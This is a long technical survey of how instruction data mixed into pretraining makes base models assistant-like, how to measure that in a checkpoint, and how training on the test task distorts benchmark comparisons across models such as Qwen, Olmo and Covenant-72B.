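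The left side measures forgetting, which is how much worse the model gets at predicting pretraining text. The sum on the right measures whether the two kinds of data pull the parameters in the same direction, and the bound allows more forgetting when they conflict. The last term is the gap between the starting loss on the fine-tuning data, J_T(θ₀), and the lowest possible loss, J_T*, scaled by a constant L for how sharply J_P can curve. Training on similar data beforehand lowers J_T(θ₀), which shrinks this term. A lower upper bound does not guarantee less forgetting, but the experiments also suggest that forgetting is reduced. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model with the mathematics mixture had a loss of 3.018 on web text, compared with 3.134 for the control.

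A developer could instead mix pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and leave the base model unchanged. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) supports this approach in experiments with a fixed total of 4 billion tokens and three target datasets, one of which was Flan. Baek and colleagues found that such replay helped their control model, which had not seen the music data in pretraining, but that it still performed much worse than the models that had.

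Everyday chat data would presumably gain less from early exposure than a subject the web barely covers, such as music notation, because the web already contains many questions with answers. In a translation experiment, Baek and colleagues found that the gain from early exposure fell from about 5% to 2% as the share of Japanese in the ordinary pretraining text rose from 0.1% to 10%.

Developers also gain more efficient LoRA fine-tuning, which Qwen gives as its reason for training the control tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. None of these comparisons measures how much that saves.

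### Costs that the benchmarks miss

Few of these experiments test how well the model continues ordinary text. HellaSwag comes fairly close, but Li and colleagues' results on it conflict. In their controlled pair, instruction data lowered the score from 63.21 to 57.80, but of the released models, the one with instruction data scored 80.69 and the one without it scored 62.63. They do not explain the reversal. *Midtraining Bridges* measures loss on web text directly, and the Flan mixture changed it by less than 0.01 in either direction. This is reassuring about a 5% share of instruction data, but the loss was measured after fine-tuning, not on the base checkpoint.

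Average loss could also fail to reflect the change that matters most to someone studying base models. If few web documents open with a bare question, a model could start answering every such question like an assistant and still predict the average document almost as well as before.

The experiments provide even less evidence about variety. Patel and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which gave one response per prompt. Akter and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem but reported only how often they were correct, so a model that repeated one solution could score as well as one that found many.

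These scores also don't measure what researchers lose when the only published base model has already had part of its assistant training. That loss falls mostly on people outside the company, so a developer choosing a mixture by benchmark has little reason to consider it. Li and colleagues did release the version without instruction data, along with a checkpoint from before the decay, which lets others measure some of these effects.

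## How can one measure how assistant-like a base checkpoint is?

Average loss can hide a checkpoint's change from continuing a text to answering a request, so one has to test for it directly. One can give the checkpoint a bare question and look at what it writes, but the result depends on the question, the prompt format and the scoring method, so the same checkpoint can look like an assistant on one test and not on another.

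### Does the model answer the question or continue it?

One measure is the answering rate, the share of a model's outputs that answer the question, correctly or not, rather than merely continue the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to find out which base models were ready for reinforcement learning. They gave 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to six base models: three Qwen2.5 models, two of them specialized in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output was an answer.

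Each model received the questions in three forms. With "no template", the prompt was the question alone. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, uses ordinary prose to describe a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering, and ends where the assistant's reasoning should begin. The Qwen-Math template puts the question in Qwen's chat format, including its special tokens, and adds an instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer.

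The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions with no template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model".

That label fits DeepSeek's statement that it did not deliberately add synthetic data. The chatbot answers in its web data evidently did not make the checkpoint answer every question. They may have been too rare, or they may have appeared on pages where a title and a username came before the question. One cannot tell from the answering rate which explanation is right.

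Mathematics is also a favorable subject for this test. A text that states a competition problem often goes on to solve it, so even a model that only continues text may write a solution. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also answered every question, so specialization in mathematics is not the whole explanation. But we can't infer from this how these models would respond to a request for a recipe. The questions are also public, so a model may have seen them with their solutions in pretraining.

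The judge's two categories are also coarse. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) lists four things that base models typically do with a request: repeat it, invent further questions, add context to it, or answer it in a way that people don't like much. The answering rate counts the last as a success and doesn't separate the other three, although a model that adds relevant context is presumably closer to answering than one that repeats the question.

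### How much the prompt format changes the score

Liu and colleagues also scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models for correctness on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared the three formats with the traditional method for base models, a prompt with four solved examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one benchmark, MATH500, and the average over all five.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average |
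|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 23.8 | 19.7 |
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-Math template | 50.6 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| No template | 69.0 | 38.2 | 33.1 |

The larger model solved 69% of the MATH500 problems when given only the question, and none with the R1 template. Testing it only with the R1 template would have suggested that it could not do mathematics, so a low score with one prompt format is poor evidence about a model's ability.

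In the first row of the table, solved examples lowered the average by 14.4 points, which is odd for a base model because such examples usually help. The examples may have been short and led the model to write shorter reasoning than it would have without them, but the comparison doesn't test this.

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation. They note that Qwen used question-answer pairs from its chat models' data when pretraining Qwen2.5-Math. They suspect that Qwen joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the combined text, which would raise log p(q, o), the log probability of the question q and the answer o together. A bare question would then look exactly like the start of a training document, and adding a template would make it look less familiar. They inferred this from the scores because they did not have the training data. They later trained a Llama model on text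 joined this way, but they reported its performance in reinforcement learning, not how often it answered bare questions.

The template that suits a model best may not be the one it was trained on. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot by the same team, compared only the two templates. The Qwen-Math template worked better for the Qwen2.5 models, but also for Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B, which there is no obvious reason to think was trained on Qwen's chat format. The plain-English instruction inside the template may have been enough to produce this result.

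### Chat tokens and the end of a turn

A more specific test is to check which special token the checkpoint uses to end its output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model normally writes until it produces an end-of-document token or reaches its length limit. A chat model ends its reply with a token from the chat template. If a base checkpoint already uses that token correctly, it has probably trained on formatted conversations.

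One can check this without a judge. Write a question and a complete answer in the chat template, and read off the probability that the model gives to the turn-ending token next. Then cut the same answer off in the middle of a sentence and read the probability again:

d = log p(end of turn | complete answer) − log p(end of turn | cut-off answer)

A large positive d means that the model connects the end-of-turn token with the end of a reply, while a d near zero means that it does not. It helps to repeat the measurement with the end-of-document token, because even a clean base model has learned that documents tend to stop after a finished sentence. If d is large for the end-of-document token but near zero for the end-of-turn token, the checkpoint can recognize an ending and lacks only the chat format.

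Developers differ in when they train chat tokens. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes chat tokens whose embeddings started at random values and stayed unchanged until mid-training. A checkpoint of either Laguna model from before mid-training would fail any test written in its chat template, regardless of its other abilities. In the larger model, M.1, the mismatch between these embeddings and the ordinary ones destabilized mid-training. The developers fixed this by giving each chat token the average embedding of the word pieces in its name, then training only these new embeddings for 100 steps. Inspecting the embeddings is therefore an unreliable test, because an averaged embedding looks sensible even before the model has seen any conversations.

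Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a counterexample to the idea that every recent Qwen base model is effectively a chat model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) wanted to compare it with its chat version on introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?", but the base model produced gibberish when they used the chat template. They concluded that it could not parse the special tokens and that the chat format comes from post-training. To get usable text, they replaced the template with the prefix "Answer the following question. Question:" before each prompt.

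The gibberish shows that Qwen3-1.7B-Base doesn't know the chat format. It doesn't show that the model saw no instruction data, since Qwen could have removed the template from its conversations, as Olmo 3's developers did. If a checkpoint wrote tool calls in its chat version's syntax, that would be evidence that it does know the format. The observation covers only one small model, and the methodological note that reports it gives no failure rate. It also doesn't apply to Qwen3.5, whose model cards state that the control tokens were trained.

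The workaround also made the two models harder to compare. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat version's replies and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. But the models received different prompts, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that the gap therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format.

### Does the model present itself as an AI?

One sign that a model has an assistant persona is that it describes itself as an AI. Answering questions is not enough, because a model can also do that in the voice of an encyclopedia or a helpful stranger. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured this self-description in eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

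Maczan prompted the base models in plain text and the chat models both with and without their chat template. Ten of the prompts invited a model to talk about itself, for example by asking it to describe what is happening computationally as it writes. Each model answered each prompt ten times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated how strongly each output referred to the model itself, from 0 to 2. It also marked disclaimers, such as "I'm just a language model", and claims of experience, such as "I feel".

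| Output on self-reference prompts | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference score (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims an experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Chat models using their template disclaimed 41 percentage points more often than base models on plain text. Switching from base to chat weights while keeping plain text accounts for 24 of those points, and adding the template accounts for the other 17. Someone who made only the first comparison, which is the natural one, would attribute all 41 points to post-training.

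The judge seems reliable on this task. Maczan labeled 87 outputs by hand and agreed with it perfectly on disclaimers, which are easy to spot. The 12% is harder to interpret. The prompt about computation strongly suggests that a machine is writing, so an AI speaker is a plausible continuation even for a model with no chatbot text in its training data. The figure is also an average over eight base models, three of them Qwen2.5, so individual models could differ widely.

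Maczan did not run the base models with the template. That combination would probably be uninformative for most older base models, but it is the most revealing one for a checkpoint trained on conversations. A base model that disclaims rarely on plain text but often in the template has learned the assistant as a character tied to that format.

Sounding helpful is weaker evidence that a base checkpoint is assistant-like than calling itself an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activations of two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to their default assistant character. It then steered the matching base models along this direction while they completed sentences about their purpose and traits. The completions tended to sound like helpful kinds of human. The paper suggests that the assistant character mainly inherits from such human characters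 and becomes associated with being an AI in post-training. A base model that sounds kind and useful may therefore just be drawing on those human characters.

Another possible test is to measure what the model predicts the user will write. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that chat models favor harmless tasks over harmful ones even when predicting the user's turn. This preference was small or close to zero in base models, so a base checkpoint with a strong preference would stand out. But pretraining also computes loss on the user's words, so a model trained on many conversations with harmless requests could learn to predict harmless requests without acquiring an assistant's preferences. How often a base model refuses harmful requests is a related measure that needs similar care.

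### How far is the base model from its chat version?

If the chat version is available, one can compare it with the base model token by token, using a method Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had the chat model reply to a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and checked where the chat model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

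For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted over 1,000 requests, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Two other pairs gave similar results. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while most of the facts were at positions where the two models agreed. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that post-training mainly teaches style.

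High agreement on this measure doesn't mean that the base model would have written the reply. At every position it is given the chat model's preceding words, and continuing a reply that has already begun is ordinary next-token prediction. Lin and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B could give a good answer if it continued from "Thank you for asking! The". If the two models agreed on 77.7% of tokens, independently at each position, they would write the same first 20 tokens only 0.777²⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time. The independence assumption is crude, but the calculation shows how a base model that never starts such a reply itself can still agree with most of its tokens.

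A measure of assistant-likeness should focus on the start of the reply, because Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models differ most there and less as the reply goes on. If a base checkpoint already agrees with its chat version on the first few tokens after a bare request, it is beginning to answer by default.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, updates the method with a measure that uses the probabilities and not just the ranks. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's distribution P and the trained model's distribution Q:

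JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 when the two models make the same predictions and log 2 when they share no likely tokens. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, using their solutions to competition problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions. The differences were again largest at the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

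These figures make the distance hard to use for ranking base models. A small distance could mean that the base model was already like an assistant, or that the developer used a post-training method that changes little. Base models from different companies also have different chat versions, so their distances have different endpoints. The method works better for comparing checkpoints from one training run with the same chat model. If the distance at the start of replies drops sharply during mid-training, the mid-training data is the likely cause.

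### Why answering does not prove that instruction data was used

A checkpoint that answers every bare request might have trained on instruction data, but it could also have needed only a small push from something else. Hewitt and colleagues showed in 2024 that a very small push can be enough.

"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" fine-tuned two base models on 1,030 responses from the LIMA dataset with the requests deleted, then compared each with a normally instruction-tuned version of the same model. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the pairwise comparisons after training on responses alone, up from 2.4% for the plain base model. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the cleaner baseline of the two, the win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

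Hewitt and colleagues estimate that a little under 10% of the responses begin by restating the request, which could still have taught the model to match responses to requests. They repeated the experiment with the restatements roughly removed, and OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before. This again suggests that the model learned to match responses to requests in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only made responses in general more probable.

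Fine-tuning on one narrow task can make a base model follow instructions outside that task. "Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" fine-tuned models only on school mathematics problems and then tested them on general requests. Against instruction-tuned versions of the same models, Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons and OLMo won 30.3%. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, a model trained this way mostly wrote a normal one. Training on poems or short Python programs also helped, but training on chess games left Llama-2-7B at 2.1%. So adding only worked mathematics to pretraining, without any chats, could produce a base model that answers everyday requests fairly often. Worked problems are also instruction data, but they are far from the assistant transcripts that people usually suspect.

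The three hand-written rules, which raised Llama-2-7B's win rate about tenfold, make the same point without any training. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each token w, given the preceding text x, by a probability from the rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and raising a score by s multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by eˢ. The ending token's score is 15i/250 at position i of the reply. At token 100 the score is 6, which makes ending about 400 times more likely relative to the unaffected tokens. Tokens already used in the reply get a penalty of 1.5. An opening angle bracket gets a penalty of 4, because the base model otherwise tends to copy the prompt's role markers and start another turn.

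A base model thus looks unlike an assistant in large part because it doesn't stop, repeats itself and copies the prompt's formatting. Any pretraining data that happens to correct these behaviors could raise the answering rate.

This weakens, but does not rule out, the inference that Qwen2.5's 100% answering rate comes from instruction data. The plain base models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments did badly, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and Llama-3.1-8B did not match Qwen on bare questions. Something in Qwen's training made the difference, and the question-answer pairs that Qwen disclosed are the best candidate, though the answering rate alone would not have identified them.

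### A small battery of tests

No single test is enough, so it makes sense to measure three things separately: what the checkpoint can do with a good prompt, what it does by default, and whether it has learned the chat format. A few hundred requests would do. They should include everyday tasks as well as mathematics, and the tester should write them from scratch so that the model cannot have seen them with answers.

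| Property | What the model receives | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Questions in several formats, including one with solved examples | Share of correct answers in the best format |
| Ability, without writing | A request followed by its own response, or by a response to another request | How often the matching response is more probable |
| Default behavior | Bare requests, and the same requests under a forum header | Share answered in each setting |
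| Format knowledge | The same requests in the chat template | Share of coherent replies, and the end-of-turn difference d |
| Persona | Questions about the speaker, with and without the template | Share of replies in which the speaker is an AI |

Scoring ability in the best format avoids mistaking a bad template for a lack of skill. Testing with the forum header shows whether the model answers everything or only what looks like the start of an instruction document. For default behavior, recording which of Lin and colleagues' four reactions occurs is more useful than recording only whether the model answered. With 200 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints could be due to chance.

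A clean base model should score well on the ability tests, answer few bare requests and make little sense in the chat template. Olmo 3 Base would presumably answer more bare requests but still struggle with the template's special tokens. A checkpoint that replies coherently in the template and ends its turns where it should has almost certainly trained on formatted conversations. This is the most informative positive result of these tests, but a model that fails in the template may still have seen conversations in plain text.

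The default answering rate is the hardest number to interpret alone, because nobody knows what rate to expect from a model trained on ordinary web text of a given year. It should be compared with the rate of a reference model, ideally a pre-anneal checkpoint from the same training run. Bilibili released versions of its 1.9-billion-parameter model trained with and without instruction data, which researchers can use to check the tests. If a test gives the same result for both versions, it is not sensitive enough to detect a 7% share of instruction data in the late mixture.

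## Does instruction data in pretraining distort benchmark comparisons?

Most people who compare base models look at a few public benchmarks, such as MMLU, and take a higher score as a sign of better pretraining. This inference fails if only one of the models has been trained on the benchmark's kind of question. On MMLU and GSM8K, the effect of such training is large enough to explain the whole lead that newer base models had over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Instruction data is one way to provide this training, but not the only one.

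### Newer and older models at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compares 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It defines "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a benchmark's task during training, which does not require having its test questions. The paper splits the models at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to resemble question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks.

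Newer models often train on more text, so comparing raw scores would be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute C as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and then fitted this regression:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The constant c is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises beyond it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is the average accuracy lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

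The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Every prompt contained five solved examples, so the gap remained despite few-shot prompting, which is the usual way to show a base model what kind of answer a test requires.

The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal, some from chance level, while the newer ones gained little. The newer models' remaining lead was small on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

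A lead can also fail to reach significance because the data is too noisy. In a related regression on the scores after fine-tuning, the newer models' estimated lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A remaining lead of more than about 1.5 points on MMLU is therefore unlikely, but a lead of 6 points on GSM8K is still compatible with the data.

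Fine-tuning could also have equalized the scores by making the newer models worse. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, did lose accuracy at the standard learning rate, so the team lowered the rate for those models. The team also tried five learning rates for each newer model on MMLU and used the best one, while keeping the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' estimated lead rose only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

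The method also assumes that, beyond some amount, more practice adds nothing. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair, because the newer models had a head start and would still have more practice in total after every model got the same extra training. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence that the fine-tuning reached the point where more practice stops helping.

### Leaked questions, familiar formats and real skill

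A newer model might score higher on MMLU because its training data included the test questions, because it was trained on questions in the same format, or because it has learned more about the subjects tested. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) points out that most developers don't publish how much of a test set appears in their training data, and that outsiders cannot measure this without access to that data.

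Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got around this by changing the format and keeping the questions. MMLU lists four answers and asks for the letter of the correct one. ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The scoring software instead computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question. For a question q with answers a₁ to a₄, the two formats select:

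Cloze: the answer i with the highest p(aᵢ | q)

Multiple choice: the answer i with the highest p(letterᵢ | q, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

A model can assign the highest probability to "Paris" after a question about France's capital and still fail the multiple-choice version, because it has not learned that a letter can stand for the text next to it. Small models, for instance, strongly tend to pick "A" whatever the question.

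| Benchmark and format | Lead of newer models at equal compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | About 7 points |
| MMLU, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Roughly as large as on MMLU |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice, after fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data | Small, not significant |

The lead depends on the question format. Leaked MMLU questions could not explain why the lead also appears on ARC and HellaSwag when they are recast as multiple choice. Leakage might explain part of the MMLU result if a model had memorized the letters of the correct answers without the answers themselves, but this assumption seems unnecessary because familiarity with the format explains all the rows. Better knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped in the cloze format too.

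In a second check, the team tried to create the gap on purpose. They took the older models with enough compute to be comparable, fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice data, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than newer models lead older ones, and the lead vanished after both groups were fine-tuned further. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K accuracy could tell older from newer models 73.9% of the time, but only 52.5% of the time after the older ones were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples. These results show that task training can produce such a gap, but not that it did so in each newer model.

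GSM8K results are harder to interpret because the test has no multiple-choice letters to learn. Its practice data contained about 200 million tokens of mathematics, which presumably taught the older models some mathematics as well as the answer format. The models' equal scores afterwards could mean that the newer models had known only what a GSM8K solution looks like, so their lead was mostly an artifact. Or the newer models may have been better at solving school problems until the older models practised on the same data, in which case the lead reflected a real skill that any of the models could acquire with little training.

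Results on harder benchmarks suggest that some of the lead is harder to remove. Newer models were ahead on all five that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried. After fine-tuning, the lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR. Leakage is unlikely to explain the original lead on either, because access to GPQA's test set is restricted and MuSR was new. But the lead fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and remained significant on both. The team suspects that its practice data did not match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When the team reduced MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

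They made no similar change to MATH, so newer models may really be better at difficult mathematics. That would fit the NVIDIA experiments by Akter and colleagues, in which a model pretrained without reasoning data did not catch up with one pretrained on it, even after twice as much fine-tuning. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because brief fine-tuning may be enough for answering with multiple-choice letters and for school arithmetic, but not for competition problems.

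### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Familiarity with a format also affects claims about emergence, where models do no better than guessing up to a certain scale and then improve sharply. Emergence matters for forecasting because an ability that shows no sign in small models is hard to predict in large ones.

The point of emergence, c in the regression, was around 10²² FLOPs (floating-point operations, the unit of compute) for the older models on MMLU, about what it took to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After the models were trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, it fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute also fitted much better, with R², the share of the variation that the line explains, rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

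Earlier work had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, where a model gets no credit for moving closer to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, which gives credit for a better probability, and the jump on MMLU remained. Switching to the cloze format made progress smoother, even when scored by ordinary accuracy. So the small models seem to have had some of the knowledge but couldn't express it as a letter. A clean base model that scores 25% on MMLU may be in the same position.

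In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked how a model learned the formats over one training run. They tested 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, asking for each fact in six formats. They counted the model as competent in a format once it reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

| Format | First competent checkpoint |
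|---|---|
| Completing a sentence; filling in a blank | 70,000 steps |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 steps |
| Choosing the answer that is not correct | 868,000 steps |
| Judging a statement true or false | After the long-context stage |

The model learned to handle simple multiple-choice questions later than formats in which it writes the answer itself, but still only about 7% of the way through the first stage of pretraining, which lasted roughly 1.4 million steps. This was long before mid-training, which included multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts. A model of this size can therefore learn the format without anyone deliberately adding instruction data late in training. A benchmark that used negated or true-or-false questions would penalize a checkpoint from before mid-training much more than a multiple-choice benchmark would. These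 timings apply to questions about easy facts, and MMLU's questions are harder.

The experiment also makes it hard to treat the cloze format as a neutral measure of knowledge. If a model stored each fact once and could use it in any format, a fact it knew in one format should be available in every other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test, it was not. Facts that the model first got right in multiple choice were especially unlikely to carry over to formats where it had to write the answer. A high multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a model can say unprompted, and a low score can understate what it knows.

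### How much of the effect comes from instruction data?

The regression cannot determine this because N indicates only when a model was trained. It groups together models whose developers added instruction data, rewrote documents as questions, or chose ordinary web pages because they raised benchmark scores.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct form of the last practice. Its method ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognize the top 10%, and uses it to filter the whole corpus. By default it keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens. Training on the filtered data prepares a model for the benchmark, even if nobody has written any instruction pairs for it. The model would still qualify as a base model by most of the criteria.

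Filtering can also bring in instruction-like text indirectly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that DCLM-Baseline, the best dataset in a pretraining data competition, was built with a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. Web pages that resemble a chat model's training data are more likely to pass such a filter. The researchers suggest that the "quality" of a pretraining dataset may partly measure how much test-like material it contains.

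Their comparison of three model families comes closer to isolating the effect of instruction data. Pythia trained on the Pile, a curated collection unlikely to contain much text like the benchmarks. Llama 2 trained mostly on web data, and Qwen1.5 had instruction data in its pretraining mixture. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored highest at any given level of compute, while all the Pythia models scored about as well as guessing. After the same fine-tuning, the three families followed very similar trends. We would expect this if instruction data had produced Qwen1.5's lead, but the rest of the families' pretraining data also differs.

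Bilibili's pair of models is better evidence because the two differed only in their instruction data. Including that data raised the MMLU score by about as much as newer models lead older ones on average, while the HellaSwag score fell. The model without it may still have been able to close some of the MMLU gap with further training.

Covenant-72B, a model that participants trained over the internet in return for rewards, shows a similar pattern within a single run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the base model's accuracy just before and just after annealing.

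| Benchmark | Before annealing | After annealing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| ARC Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 |

Only the MMLU score changed much. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.4 points at this level, so the 4.6-point gain is not noise, though most of the other changes could be. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 on MMLU in the same evaluation. Covenant-72B scored below that before annealing and above it afterwards, so which model ranks higher depends on which Covenant checkpoint is called the base model.

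The annealing phase used 14.2 billion tokens, or about 1.3% of all training tokens. Roughly 27% of these, less than 4 billion, were instruction data, 20% were synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics. The remaining quarter was ordinary web text, included to limit forgetting. The learning rate also rose again and then fell quickly. Any of these changes could have raised the MMLU score, so the table does not isolate the effect of the instruction data.

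The pattern looks like an effect of format. Lidin and colleagues used the same evaluation software as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which presents ARC and HellaSwag as cloze tests and MMLU as multiple choice. If the annealing data had mainly taught the model more science, ARC scores should have improved too. Lidin and colleagues instead interpret the table as showing a slight loss on simple tasks and a gain on complex ones. They released checkpoints from the run, so anyone could test the two interpretations by running MMLU in cloze form before and after annealing. If the gain disappeared in that form, it would have come from the format.

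Even before annealing, the model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a large model trained for long enough evidently learns to answer multiple-choice questions from web text. But this model's web text came from the DCLM project, whose filter favored instruction-like pages, and that may have helped. For models like this one, instruction data probably shifts MMLU scores by a few points. That is much less than the gain from fine-tuning in some older models, which had started near chance, but it is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

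### Is it unfair to train for the test?

A developer could reasonably object that none of this is cheating. People want models that answer questions, so learning to answer them makes a model better, and calling its score distorted penalizes useful work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They call training on the test task "not a malpractice" and compare it to high-altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

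Whether the score is misleading depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. Someone who will use a checkpoint as released should want the score to include everything the model learned, including from practice. The score is less useful to someone choosing a base model to fine-tune, because fine-tuning will provide the practice anyway. It is most misleading as evidence about pretraining itself, for instance that a model learns more per unit of compute with one developer's web data or architecture. After the adjustment, the improvement in accuracy for a given amount of compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

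Even apart from practice, newer models still have the advantage of needing much less compute to run for similar performance. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters. The two took similar amounts of compute to train because the smaller model was trained on many more tokens, so a comparison at equal training compute leaves out this advantage.

### Training every model before the test

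The remedy that follows from these experiments is train-before-test, which gives every model the same task training before comparing scores. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary evaluation to giving students an exam when some happen to have taken a course that covered it. Train-before-test is like giving them all the same course first.

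Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 24 benchmarks and 61 base and chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set using LoRA, chose the best version on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test set. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which for two rankings without ties is:

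τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average τ was 0.52 under ordinary evaluation, so two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time. After train-before-test, the average was 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test in which models write out their answers, was among the benchmarks that disagreed most with the others under ordinary evaluation. Its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

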